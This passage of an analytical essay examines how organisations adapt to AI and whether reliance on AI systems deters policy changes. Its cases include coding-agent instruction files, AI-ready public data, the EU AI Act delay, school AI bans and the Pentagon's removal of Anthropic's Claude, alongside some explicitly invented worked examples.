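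The timing of changes in file names suggests that Anthropic also eventually adapted to its users, although it doesn't show Anthropic's reasons. Until September 18, 2026, Claude Code did not read AGENTS.md, a format shared by different companies' agents. Many projects therefore kept a second file just for Claude Code. In 1,540 of them, CLAUDE.md simply pointed to AGENTS.md, which took very little effort. New projects had already moved to the shared format before Anthropic supported it. Between January and August 2025, 73.7 per cent of new adopters started with CLAUDE.md, but since May 2026 only 17.1 per cent have.

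### Do the instructions help?

Developers write these files because they expect agents to do worse without them. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested that expectation with four AI models on 300 tasks from well-known software projects and 138 from lesser-known projects whose developers had written instruction files. Each agent tried all the tasks without a file and with an AI-generated one. It also tried the 138 tasks with the developers' own files.

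The AI-generated files reduced success by 0.5 per cent on the first group and 2 per cent on the second, but both differences could easily be due to chance. They also raised the cost of running the agents by 20 and 23 per cent, because the agents followed the instructions and did more exploring and testing. Developers' own files raised success by 2.4 per cent on average, which could also be due to chance, though they did significantly better than the AI-generated ones.

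Khatri (2026) reached a similar result in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, with 288 runs on 17 tasks. Claude Code solved 53.3 per cent without the file and 55.6 per cent with it, while OpenAI's Codex went from 58.8 to 56.9 per cent. The sample was too small to support much of a conclusion on its own. By Khatri's calculation, the study would have missed even a 30-point improvement 43 per cent of the time. Both studies also used models that their makers have since replaced.

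One exception was a project whose file warned that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. With that warning in its instructions, Claude ran the full set 2.4 times per attempt on average instead of 3.7, and finished in nearly a quarter less time. Khatri found this only by looking for explanations afterwards, on five tasks. But it is plausible that the warning helped when a general description of the project didn't, because an agent can read the code for itself but can't tell how long the tests take until it has run them.

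If most of the other instructions do little, many developers have adapted to failures that would not have happened. They seldom find out, because they rarely remove an instruction to see whether it matters. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tracked 247,694 instructions in 1,867 projects. The number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its life. About two thirds of the instructions that were removed disappeared in wholesale rewrites, after which the files grew again, faster than before.

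Chakrabarti argues that instructions accumulate because developers forget why they added them. Adding an instruction is easy, but deleting one might bring back an old problem. Testing each instruction separately isn't enough, because when two cover the same problem, either looks unnecessary while the other is there. A complete check would have to try every combination, or about 550 billion for the median file of 39 instructions. As this explanation predicts, developers become less likely to delete an instruction the longer it has been in the file. If they were mainly clearing out obsolete rules, they should be most likely to delete the old ones.

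He also ran an experiment in which AI systems maintained a set of instructions over 51 rounds. The systems saw only which hidden requirements the results had failed. Without notes, they ended with 211 per cent more instructions than the reference set. When they could attach a note explaining each instruction, they ended with 1.4 per cent more, and performance was the same. The tasks were artificial writing exercises, so real projects may gain less.

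Instruction files are good evidence that organisations using AI change their documents for it, partly in advance. But the files only take some time to write and make the agent somewhat more expensive to run. Unless a project gave up something else it wanted, this work is upkeep, even where the effort is wasted.

### Choosing code that suits the agent

A team might give up more by choosing its programming language or components to suit an AI. GitHub reported that TypeScript became the most used language on its site in August 2025, with 66 per cent more contributors than a year earlier. TypeScript lets programmers declare what kind of value each variable holds, so software can catch mismatches before the program runs. In *Why AI is pushing developers toward typed languages* (2025), GitHub links the growth to AI and cites a study in which 94 per cent of compilation errors in AI-generated code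 were type-check failures. That figure excludes faults that a compiler does not report.

GitHub also acknowledges another possible explanation. Several popular web frameworks now set up new projects in TypeScript by default, and many developers may have kept the default without thinking about AI. GitHub's *Octoverse* report describes only a correlation between AI adoption and changing language preferences, and GitHub sells an AI coding tool. It is also unclear whether a team gives anything up by moving to TypeScript, since the same checks catch human mistakes.

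The same may be true of tidying code. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026) found that AI models were less likely to break a program when they reorganised code that was already easy for people to maintain. One of the agents tested, Claude Code, made such cautious changes that the difference was not significant. If code that is easier for people to work with is also easier for AI, a team can prepare for AI by following practices that good programmers already recommended.

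The best software library for a team (a library is a package of ready-made code) could differ from the one its AI model uses best. *Rethinking Technology Stack Selection with AI Coding Proficiency* (2025) proposes that teams consider how well an AI model can use a library when choosing one. Models presumably do best with libraries that appear often in their training data. If a team rejected a faster or safer library because its agent kept misusing it, the team would be giving up something it valued to keep using the agent, and that would be leverage. The paper does not document a team doing this.

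### Public data for chatbots

Governments have begun rearranging the data they publish so that AI systems can find and interpret it. In Britain, this came after AI models had largely failed to use official statistics correctly. The Open Data Institute, a research and advocacy body, found that a major collection of web pages used to train AI models contained 13,556 pages from the government's data site. But when it asked AI models 195 questions, they correctly cited the site's statistics in only five cases. One reason was that departments often published data in formats that the software collecting the pages did not fully support.

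The UK government's *Guidelines and best practices for making government datasets ready for AI* (2026), published in January, says that the quality, structure and governance of data still limit how well AI can work. Departments received an action plan and a self-assessment checklist, according to Global Government Forum's *New guidelines aim to make UK government datasets AI-ready* (2026).

The US Department of Commerce's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Open Data* (2025) gives guidance on matters such as documentation, file formats and licensing. According to FedScoop, the department wanted AI tools to give more accurate answers and to use its official figures ahead of less reliable sources. When it announced the working group that would draft the guidance, it gave the example of someone asking ChatGPT about the population of Suitland, Maryland. The department anticipated that people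 would put such questions to chatbots instead of visiting its website. No AI company appears to have threatened to leave its figures out.

A department in that position needs AI to reach the public, much as a listed company needs it to reach investors, but doesn't need it to do its own work. The British guidance also covers public bodies that adopt AI themselves, which is closer to the case of the benefits office.

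Clear labels and consistent formats also help human researchers, and governments were already trying to improve them. In 2023, for instance, the UK government published a framework for judging the quality of an organisation's data practices, and its Government Digital Service (GDS) has since been building on it. So some of this work would probably have happened anyway, and most of it looks like upkeep. A statistics office would be sacrificing something if it dropped a careful footnote because chatbots kept garbling it, or stopped collecting written comments because they didn't fit a table, but neither change would appear in the published guidance.

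Guidelines are also better evidence of what officials intend than of what departments do. In March 2026, two months after the British guidelines appeared, *UK public data 'not yet usable' for AI* (Horton, 2026) reported that an Open Data Institute prototype bringing together more than 100,000 public datasets had raised serious concerns about their quality and accessibility. In June, GDS's *Data maturity the foundation for AI ready public sector data* (2026) described a pilot with The National Archives. Early results suggested that AI gave much better answers when it reached the data through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI systems to outside sources. If later results confirm this, departments may be able to leave more of their data as it is and add a connection to it.

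### Wider lines on the road

Road authorities have made a similar adjustment for driverless cars, which use cameras to find the edges of a lane. The US Federal Highway Administration added a part on automated vehicles to its national manual of signs and markings in December 2023. The new part encourages authorities to paint lines on freeways at least six inches wide, where four inches had been common.

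The industry had complained before then. Reuters reported in 2016 that a prototype had lost track of the lane in Los Angeles, and that the Volvo executive demonstrating it told the city's mayor to paint the roads. The new markings therefore followed both a failure and a demand, although most authorities that repaint a road for these cars will do so before any local trouble. The authorities also don't rely on the cars to run the road.

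Wider lines also help human drivers, especially at night, so some authorities would have painted them anyway. The extra paint costs money but doesn't compromise any other aim. A city would compromise pedestrian safety, however, if it gave up a safer street design because the design confused the cameras.

### People who keep AI working

Organisations also rearrange their staff's work around AI. For example, Duke University Hospital introduced Sepsis Watch in 2018 to predict which emergency patients would develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins described in 2020 how specialist nurses monitored the system's warnings and telephoned the emergency doctors. The nurses had to decide how to raise a machine's warning with a busy doctor who had seen the patient in person, and the software did not provide much of the skill this required.

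The hospital relied on an AI system and planned a new routine for it before launch. It had reason to, since doctors tend to ignore automatic alerts when they get too many. The routine took up nurses' time, but a study of one hospital can't easily establish what they would otherwise have been doing, or whether they had to give up other valuable work.

In *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts*, Dennison, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied eight AI services in health, education, farming and law across seven countries. The services ranged from a chatbot for cataract patients in India to a text-message service reaching about 350,000 women in Africa. In 17 interviews with developers and specialists, the researchers found that human labour was central to making every system work. Developers and field workers gathered local-language data, adapted the systems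 to local customs and checked their output. The researchers concluded that this labour mattered more to safety and effectiveness than technical expertise alone.

Much of this effort changed the AI to suit its users, so it is weak evidence that institutions change to suit AI. The researchers also chose services that were already running and interviewed people who had helped to build or introduce them. The sample would therefore exclude services that collapsed for lack of staff and clinics that did just as well without AI.

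Dennison and colleagues recall an earlier project that went wrong partly because nobody made such adjustments. One Laptop per Child distributed cheap computers to schools in poorer countries, but many teachers had no training, the curriculum stayed the same, and some schools lacked reliable electricity. Pupils often left the laptops unused or played games on them. Institutions may carry on as before when they receive a new technology, particularly if their work doesn't depend on it.

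### Adapting against AI

Some organisations change their routines to defeat an AI system. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that when hiring software arrives, personnel departments may revise their workflows "to accommodate or counteract the tool." Their paper is an argument rather than a study of actual departments. One way to tell accommodation from counteraction is to ask whether the organisation would have a problem or be relieved if the system disappeared.

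A school that replaces take-home essays with supervised tests because pupils use chatbots is counteracting AI. It may do this before catching any pupil, and it may give up a lot, since a long essay teaches things that a two-hour test can't. But the school isn't protecting its own use of the chatbot, so the loss is not leverage in the sense that applies to the benefits office. If the school kept its essays but shortened them because its marking software handled short answers better, it would be giving up part of the exercise to keep a tool it relied on.

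An organisation can use AI itself while also responding to other people's use of it. A recruiter might use AI to sort applications and add a telephone interview to catch candidates who used AI to write theirs. The interview is a response to the candidates' use of AI, so counting it as an adaptation to the recruiter's own software would overstate how far the recruiter had adapted to that software. The interview might make it easier to stop using the software, because staff would be talking to candidates again.

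## Does reliance on AI keep policy questions off the agenda?

Most of the adjustments researchers have measured required little more than time and money from organisations. An institution may give up much more when it avoids a rule because the rule would disrupt its AI, but this is harder to detect, since people rarely announce rules they decide not to propose. The benefits office's privacy officer at least wrote a draft, but in another office the subject might never have come up.

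### What an investigator would have to show

An investigator who wanted to show that reliance on AI produced a non-decision would first have to find a latent issue. Some claimants, caseworkers or managers must want the rule, even if they say so only in confidence. Otherwise Polsby's objection applies, because the investigator has just picked a rule that outsiders would like the office to adopt.

The investigator also needs a comparable institution that relies less on AI and did raise the issue, as East Chicago did with dirty air while Gary kept quiet. Finally, there must be evidence that fear of disruption helped keep the issue off the agenda, such as an email, the minutes of a meeting or matching accounts from several people present. Documents from the time are better than later interviews, because managers who have to explain why they never protected claimants' privacy may find it convenient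 to blame the software.

Comparing two offices cannot by itself explain why they differ, since one may have a bolder director. An email from worried staff can suggest a reason, but it doesn't prove that the worry decided anything. Such an email can still help when either of two pressures would be enough to stop a proposal, a case that a comparison would miss. The record should also show whether staff feared a fault in the model or a response from its provider.

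### A study on Crenson's pattern

Crenson looked closely at two neighbouring cities and then more broadly at 51. Researchers could do the same with benefits offices that work under the same law and handle similar numbers of claims. They would measure reliance by the share of claims that pass through the model, the number of clerks who can still sort by hand, and how long it would take to replace the model. They would then search minutes and drafts to find out when each office first discussed redacting medical letters, if it ever did. They would also use confidential interviews to identify offices where people wanted redaction but kept quiet.

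An office's staffing and caseload would also be more reliable measures than industry's reputation for power, which in the cities Crenson studied may have resulted from the lack of debate about air pollution.

But the offices that care least about privacy may adopt AI soonest, and they would have said little about redaction anyway. Heavy users may also run into more problems with the model, which would give them more to discuss and could hide any silencing effect. The researchers could deal with some of this by comparing redaction with a privacy rule that doesn't affect the model, such as locking up paper files at night. The figures below are invented.

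| Offices | Discussed redacting files | Discussed locking up paper files |
|---|---|---|
| Low reliance on AI | 60% | 55% |
| High reliance on AI | 25% | 50% |

Here the heavy users are 35 percentage points less likely to discuss redaction, but only 5 points less likely to discuss locking up paper. They seem to care slightly less about privacy in general, which would account for 5 of the 35 points. The other 30 could come from relying on the model, though redaction might also be more work in an office with more digital files.

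A good time to compare offices would be after a news story, such as a hospital leak, that made all of them think about medical letters. It could also help if several experienced clerks in one office happened to retire in the same year, because that office would then depend more on the model for reasons unrelated to its views on privacy. But such comparisons would not reveal a rule that every office avoids.

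### Europe postpones its high-risk rules

The European Union delayed rules that would have affected AI systems already in use. Its AI Act, which became law in 2024, places special duties on high-risk systems. Some are high-risk because of what people use them for, such as sorting job applicants, and others because they form part of a regulated product, such as a lift. The European Commission proposed changes to the Act on November 19, 2025, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before many of the duties were due to start.

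| Why the system is high-risk | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Its use | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| It is part of a regulated product | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

One of these duties is the conformity assessment, a check that a system meets the Act's requirements, so the delay also postpones a form of audit.

Officials may delay or soften a rule for several reasons, and each would leave different evidence.

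| Possible reason | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Unreadiness | The standards, staff or guidance that the rule requires do not exist |
| Open lobbying | Companies publicly ask for a change, and officials then make it |
| Hope of investment | The concession mainly helps companies that have yet to build or sell anything |
| Rivalry with China | Officials worry in drafting papers about falling behind Chinese developers |
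| Fear of losing a working system | The concession covers systems in use but not new ones, and officials discuss who would be left without them |

There is strong evidence that preparations for the EU's AI Act were incomplete. A company that follows the EU's harmonised standards can presume that it complies with the matching parts of the Act, which makes the standards important to anyone preparing for it. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission asked two European standards bodies in May 2023 to write them by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025. One standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. In the amending law's preamble, legislators blamed the delay on the late standards and on member states that had been slow to set up supervisory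 authorities.

The Commission first proposed tying the start of the duties to readiness. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), legislators replaced this with fixed delays. If the standards arrive early, a fixed date gives companies more time than unreadiness alone would justify. But it also means the duties won't be postponed again just because the standards are late, and legislators wrote that they wanted to avoid further delays.

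The preamble also mentions competitiveness and innovation, which is consistent with hoping to attract investment, as Lindblom would expect governments to do. It does not mention China, although some officials may have had China in mind when writing about competitiveness. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real." On that view, Brussels gained time but did not give businesses the relief it had promised.

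Fear of losing working systems is most plausible as an explanation for the exemptions. The 2024 Act already contained a grace period for high-risk systems on the market before the duties begin, and the amending law clarifies how far it extends. If a provider has lawfully sold even one unit by then, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A provider might put off a safer design because releasing it would bring in all the duties at once.

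Legislators also gave providers of generative AI already on the market four extra months, until December 2, 2026, to start marking its output as artificial. The preamble says this was to let them adapt "without disrupting the market." This is the closest the preamble comes to evidence that reliance on AI influenced legislators, but it refers to a market rather than to a hospital or public office that would lose a system. Legislators often spare things that already exist. A new building code, for example, seldom requires owners to rebuild old houses. To attribute the exemptions to reliance on AI, a researcher would have to show that the EU treated AI more generously than products on which nobody depends.

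The same law bans some AI systems that people were already using. It prohibits systems intended to produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that foreseeably produce such images and lack adequate safeguards. Legislators cited the widespread use of these systems as a reason to act. Their popularity did not prevent the ban, perhaps because no institution needed them for its work, although the harm they do is probably enough to explain it.

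The delay was an open decision rather than a non-decision, because the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, openly agreed to postpone high-risk duties that were already law. But it reversed an earlier decision, and Friedrich looked for such reversals. If investigators could trace this one to AI providers, his rule would suggest looking for stricter duties that officials have since decided not to propose. So far, the evidence points more clearly to late work by two standards bodies.

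The member states may offer a better comparison. All 27 had to set up authorities to supervise compliance with the Act, and some were late. If governments that rely heavily on AI in their own offices took longest, and were not equally slow to implement other EU laws, their reliance might have contributed, even if nobody lobbied them.

Procurement conditions would be easier to investigate than a continental law, because a ministry usually keeps the drafts of a tender. Suppose an early draft requires the winning model to work on redacted files, and the requirement disappears after comments from the office that uses the current model. The comments might show whether staff feared losing that model. If a bidder objected instead, the ministry may have given in to lobbying. If no product could yet meet the requirement, the cause would be unreadiness. An investigator could apply the same distinctions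 to a postponed audit. The delay is due to unreadiness if the auditor has no agreed method, and to reliance on the model if the office refuses to take it offline for a week.

### Companies that say what they want

US Steel took almost no part in Gary's discussions of air pollution, but companies that make or use AI have been far more outspoken. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, signed an open letter asking the European Commission to pause the AI Act for two years. Officials who read it did not have to guess what these companies wanted. The Commission proposed its own delay in November.

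The European Union's original Act required every organisation that provided or used AI to ensure that its staff understood the technology well enough. The EU replaced this with a duty to take measures that support staff in learning about AI. Legislators acknowledged in the preamble that outside advice had influenced them. Stakeholders had reported that such a strict obligation did not suit everyone, and data suggested that it particularly burdened smaller companies. Legislators therefore softened the rule in response to stated concerns, without anyone having to guess at a hidden reaction.

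Open lobbying also makes any silent influence harder to detect. Officials who drop a rule may be doing what a company asked, avoiding what they think it would do next, or protecting software their own department uses. The final text looks the same in each case. A company that publicly opposes a rule also helps put the question on the agenda, as the campaigner in Gary had wished US Steel would. Once people are openly debating whether to delay the high-risk duties, Bachrach and Baratz's idea of a non-decision no longer applies.

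Silent influence is more likely on issues too small to attract lobbyists, such as whether an office redacts doctors' letters or how long a hospital keeps a manual backup. It could also follow an open conflict. For example, an official who watched the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic might leave a restriction out of the next contract before anyone has objected to it.

### Undoing what an earlier government built

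A government may hesitate to dismantle an AI system simply because rebuilding the procedures around it would be expensive. Peterson (2026) explores this with a formal model in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*. An agency that uses AI to help decide cases needs stable criteria and good records so that courts and auditors can check the results. The criteria and records make open abuse easier to catch, but they also help a later government that wants to abuse its power, because its officials can redraft a measure until it passes the checks. Peterson calls the boundary between measures that pass and measures that trigger a challenge the "alignment surface."

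In the model, the probability that a hostile government finds a harmful measure that passes is 1 − exp(−(μ + ηxs)). Here x is the share of official decisions that go through AI-assisted review, s is how standardised the criteria are, μ is the risk without the system, and η scales the risk the system adds. Stronger safeguards reduce μ and η. Because x and s are multiplied, standardising the criteria adds more risk when the system handles more decisions.

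In an appendix, Peterson considers an agency left with more standardisation than is safe after a temporary push for efficiency. A later democratic government can undo some of it while keeping the records that auditors need. Each further step costs at least as much as the one before, and every step costs more in a larger system. If the first step is worth its cost but the last one needed for safety is not, the government removes some of the excess standardisation but stops before reaching a safe level.

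In the simplest version of Peterson's model, the cost of one more small step of repair is κ(1 + φx)u, where x is the share of decisions an agency sends through AI, u is the amount of repair already done, and κ and φ set the level of costs. If we use invented values of κ = 1 and φ = 4, the cost is 2u for an agency that sends a quarter of its decisions through AI and 4u for one that sends three quarters. If each step is worth 0.8 to both agencies, the agency with the smaller system stops repairing at u = 0.4 and the one with the larger system stops at u = 0.2, because further steps would cost more than they are worth. If safety requires u = 0.3, only the smaller system becomes safe.

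Peterson accordingly predicts "unequal rollback across units" that inherited different installed systems. This prediction comes from a model, and the paper contains no data on real agencies. Peterson assumes that larger systems are harder to repair, so the model can't be evidence that they are. He also holds the share of decisions that go through AI fixed during the repair, which rules out the most obvious form of rollback, using less AI. Each step of repair may be worth more in a larger system because it can remove more risk, so for some parameter values the agency with more AI could undo more.

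Researchers could check the prediction by comparing agencies after a newly elected government orders them all to cut back on AI. If the agencies with the largest systems cut back least, the cost of rebuilding would be enough to explain it, even if nobody anticipated a provider's reaction. A more immediate problem for the model is its assumption that the share of AI use is fixed, since some public bodies have recently switched AI off.

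### School districts that switched AI off

In September 2026 the two largest school districts in the United States restricted students' use of generative AI. New York City planned a one-year pause for everyone through eighth grade, about 600,000 children or two thirds of its students (Gould, 2026, *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade*). High school students could still use it in limited ways, such as learning about AI. Officials were also disabling AI features in 38 software programs that schools already used (Chalkbeat, 2026, *NYC's new school AI ban explained*).

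Los Angeles went further and blocked all generative AI tools on student laptops and tablets. Dale (2026) reports in *LAUSD students barred from AI use* that the decision surprised the school board and parents. But the subject was not new. On the day of the announcement, Dale (2026) had described in *How will LAUSD students use AI?* how the district was reconsidering its use of AI and how the public could take part.

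These decisions are good evidence against any general claim that officials are afraid to restrict AI once it is in use. They are weaker evidence about institutions that depend on AI, because the two districts probably didn't depend much on what they removed. Teachers can teach fractions without a chatbot, for example. Los Angeles launched its own AI platform, Ed, in March 2024, but it later failed (Blume, 2026, *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*). New York officials admitted that they had little hard data on how much AI schools were using, so they are unlikely to have carefully estimated what schools would lose without it.

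Both districts had banned ChatGPT before, Los Angeles in December 2022 and New York in January 2023 (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America’s Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*). By May 2023 New York's schools chancellor was ready to "embrace" the chatbot's potential, and in August the Los Angeles superintendent was considering a more permissive policy. Schools are unlikely to have become dependent on ChatGPT within those few months, especially while it was banned. The chancellor seems to have changed course because of what the technology might offer. Districts that can ban a tool, reconsider and ban it again within four years can probably withdraw it without much disruption.

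New York's exemptions may be a better guide to where reliance matters. The city kept assistive technology for students with disabilities and for those learning English, some of whom might struggle to follow a lesson without it. We would expect this if officials avoided rules that disrupt tools people need. However, the exemptions could be good policy rather than a concession, since the city has legal duties towards disabled students and presumably wants them to learn.

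The city also prohibited teachers from using AI for grading. This is closer to the benefits example, because teachers who used AI to finish their grading now have to spend more time on it. But the extra hours fall mainly on teachers, so officials may have found this ban easier to adopt than a benefits manager would find a ban that left the whole office with a backlog.

Public pressure probably mattered as well. Chalkbeat reports that New York had delayed earlier AI guidance in June after a backlash. Parents can see a chatbot on a child's laptop, whereas claimants are less likely to demand a rule about a model sorting their medical letters because they can't see it. Comparing districts that use different amounts of AI in their own administration would be a stronger test than these student bans. Researchers could ask whether a district that uses AI to assign school places or plan bus routes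 is slower to discuss restricting those systems than restricting classroom chatbots.

### Restricting part of a service

A regulator can also restrict one part of an AI service and leave the rest running. In an invented example, a state bars a company's driverless taxis from freeways after several drive into a construction closure, but lets them keep operating on city streets.

The state would not need the taxis for its own work, so it would resemble the benefits office even less than the school districts do. Passengers would rely on the cars somewhat, but those who lost a freeway ride could usually take a slower route or call a human driver. A ban like this would therefore be weak evidence of how officials treat a system they cannot easily replace.

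A regulator who cared only about safety might have let the city service continue, since the trouble arose on a freeway. The decision could also reflect leverage, because more people would complain if all the cars stopped. Internal drafts could help settle this. If they showed that officials wanted a wider suspension but dropped it because too many passengers now depended on the cars, officials would have given up some safety to keep the service running. The leverage explanation would also be more convincing if a state with few driverless cars suspended them everywhere after a similar incident.

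## What it costs to withdraw an AI system, and how much leverage that gives

A regulator would accept less road safety to keep driverless taxis only if it thought losing them would be worse. The benefits office faces the same kind of choice about its privacy rule, and a small calculation can show when fear of losing the model would determine its decision. Real withdrawals help test whether that fear is justified, because they show what institutions lost and which decisions they softened in the process.

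### An illustrative calculation

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the managers value a strict privacy rule at 10 and a lax one at 6, provided the model keeps working. They think the strict rule has a 30 per cent chance of disabling the model, while the lax rule carries no such risk. Without the model, the office would lose 20 (the withdrawal cost), even after clerks had taken over as much of the sorting as they could.

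The strict rule is then worth 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 4 on average, less than the lax rule's 6, so the office picks the lax rule. An identical office would pick the strict rule if its model were certain to work under either one. The leverage is the 4 points of privacy (10 − 6) that the office gives up to keep the model.

Now suppose the office trains more clerks, so that losing the model would cost only 10. The strict rule is then worth 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 7, which makes it the better choice. Training the extra clerks therefore changes the policy, even if they never sort a claim.

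For any loss L, the strict rule is worth 10 − 0.3L. The lax rule is worth 6, so it becomes the better choice once L exceeds 4 ÷ 0.3, or about 13.3. A loss of 50 would give no more leverage over this rule than a loss of 20, because the office has only 4 points to give up by switching. But the larger loss would make the office willing to give up more in other decisions. To avoid a 30 per cent chance of losing 20, the office would sacrifice up to 6 points elsewhere. If the provider credibly threatened to cut it off for certain, it would sacrifice up to 20.

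| | Chance of losing the model | Cost of losing it | Strict rule | Lax rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers' estimate | 30% | 20 | 4 | 6 |
| With a better fallback | 30% | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| With a lower risk | 10% | 20 | 8 | 6 |

The 30 per cent could be the chance that the model misreads edited files, that the provider refuses to support them, or that the new redaction software crashes the server. The office shelves the rule in each case. If the model did have aims, they would affect the result only by changing the size of the risk or the loss.

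### Giving way for nothing

The last row of the table describes an office that overestimated the risk of losing the model. If the true chance was 10 per cent, the strict rule was worth 8, but the managers settled for 6. This is a misanticipated reaction, the mistake that Bachrach and Baratz described in their footnote.

Managers can misjudge the risk and still choose the right rule. With a loss of 20, the two rules are equally good when the risk is 20 per cent, so managers who guess 30 per cent when the true risk is 25 per cent still make the right choice.

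Suppose the managers could first run a trial on copies of old files that would show for certain whether the strict rule disables the model. They estimate a 70 per cent chance that they could then adopt the strict rule safely and a 30 per cent chance that they would keep the lax one. Running the trial first has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8, compared with 6 if they decide without it. The trial is therefore worth up to 2.8 to them, which is more than half of the 4 they would gain by replacing the lax rule with a strict one that works.

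Without a trial, mistakes of this kind tend to last. An office that underestimates the risk will find out when claims pile up, but if it overestimates the risk and drops the rule, the model carries on working and the managers never see evidence that they were wrong. Over the years an office could accumulate many needless concessions, much as software projects accumulate instructions for their coding agents that nobody dares to delete.

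Institutions don't publish figures like these. But when one tries to remove a system, an observer can apply Friedrich's test and look for decisions that officials reversed, delayed or weakened once they faced the cost.

### The Pentagon gives up Claude

The best-documented attempt to withdraw an AI system began in February 2026. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that Claude was until recently the only large language model publicly known to run on the Pentagon's classified networks. Claude's terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

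In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow every lawful use. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts what followed. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two. On February 24 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at a meeting with the company, then gave it three days to agree. Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products immediately, but allowed departments such as the Pentagon six months. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label Congress had created for adversaries who might sabotage military systems.

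Officials knew that the move would hurt the Pentagon. Eleven days earlier, a senior official had told reporters that rival models "are just behind" in specialised government work, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026). The Pentagon accepted the loss and kept its demand, so anticipating the loss was not enough to make it yield.

It did soften several of its decisions afterwards.

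| Original decision | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Military contractors may do no business at all with Anthropic | The Pentagon limited the ban to work on defence contracts |
| The Pentagon will remove Claude by August 27 | The deadline moved to September 2, then to September 29 |
| Removal applies to every system | Units could seek exemptions for critical work |
| No federal agency will use Anthropic's products | The National Security Agency (NSA) used a newer Anthropic model, and a presidential memorandum allowed waivers |

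The exemptions are easier to connect with reliance on Claude than the narrower ban on contractors is. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) attributes the narrower ban to the legal problems of the broad one. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* quotes the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, who would consider exemptions only where "no viable alternative exists."

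The 33-day slip in the deadline is harder to interpret. It happened mostly because Davies issued a second memo on April 2 that restarted the 180-day period. That memo was almost identical to the first but no longer called Anthropic an unacceptable supply-chain risk. A week earlier, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, had temporarily blocked that designation but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers by lawful means. Davies may therefore have issued the new memo to fix the legal problem rather than because staff couldn't manage without Claude.

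### What the removal cost

Many of those staff did object. In a Reuters report carried by Air Force Times (2026) in March, Pentagon employees and contractors called Claude better than the alternatives. Some were "slow-rolling" its replacement, and others had gone back to searching large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel. Palantir, which supplies the military's Maven system for analysing intelligence and choosing targets, would have to rebuild parts of its software. The head of one contractor estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

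One agency's chief information officer planned to delay, expecting the government and Anthropic to settle before the deadline. They did not settle, but Lin's order suspended the president's ban a week after the report, so the delay may have helped anyway.

Six months later the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, gave a much more positive account. He said the move off Anthropic was about 90 per cent complete and that Maven had switched "months ago," according to Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. He also said Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. In October Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said on television that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude, with no effect on operations, as Stan (2026) reports in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced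 Anthropic’s AI*.

Neither man is neutral. Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic and written the case against it, and Sankar's company sells a platform on which customers can change models. *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of a BBC report, gives a different account. Several sources told the BBC that the military was still using Claude at the start of October, including in operations against Iran. A former official said that such tools were not "plug and play" and that removing them would be painful.

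Even by the BBC's account, the Pentagon removed Claude in a little over seven months. The contractor's estimate of 12 to 18 months was for replacing one existing system with a new one, so it was too pessimistic for most of this work. The people who rely on a tool are well placed to know what they would lose, but they also have a reason to exaggerate the loss. In the benefits office, managers who believed such warnings might put the loss at 20 when it was really 10, and shelve a rule that was worth adopting.

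Nobody has published a measure of how much work the military lost while replacing Claude. One official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home. But the official blamed the difference on the government's platform, which allowed no agents and no connection to email, rather than on the models that had replaced Claude.

Civilian agencies moved much faster than the Pentagon. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for the government, and the Office of Personnel Management both suspended Claude on the day of Trump's order. The Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. This looks like Crenson's comparison between cities, with the more dependent institution taking longer to act. But the Pentagon's delay may have had more to do with military procedure than with Claude's value. The president had given the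 Pentagon extra time, and anything new on a classified network has to pass security reviews. Installing Microsoft Office there can take months, a former Pentagon official told Scientific American.

### Whose reaction did people fear?

The managers in the benefits office are afraid of losing a model. In Anthropic's case, much of the anticipation was about what the government would do. Within days of Hegseth's announcement, ten defence start-ups backed by one investment firm had stopped using Claude for defence work and were replacing it, as Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* reports. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic about the consequences of being associated with it.

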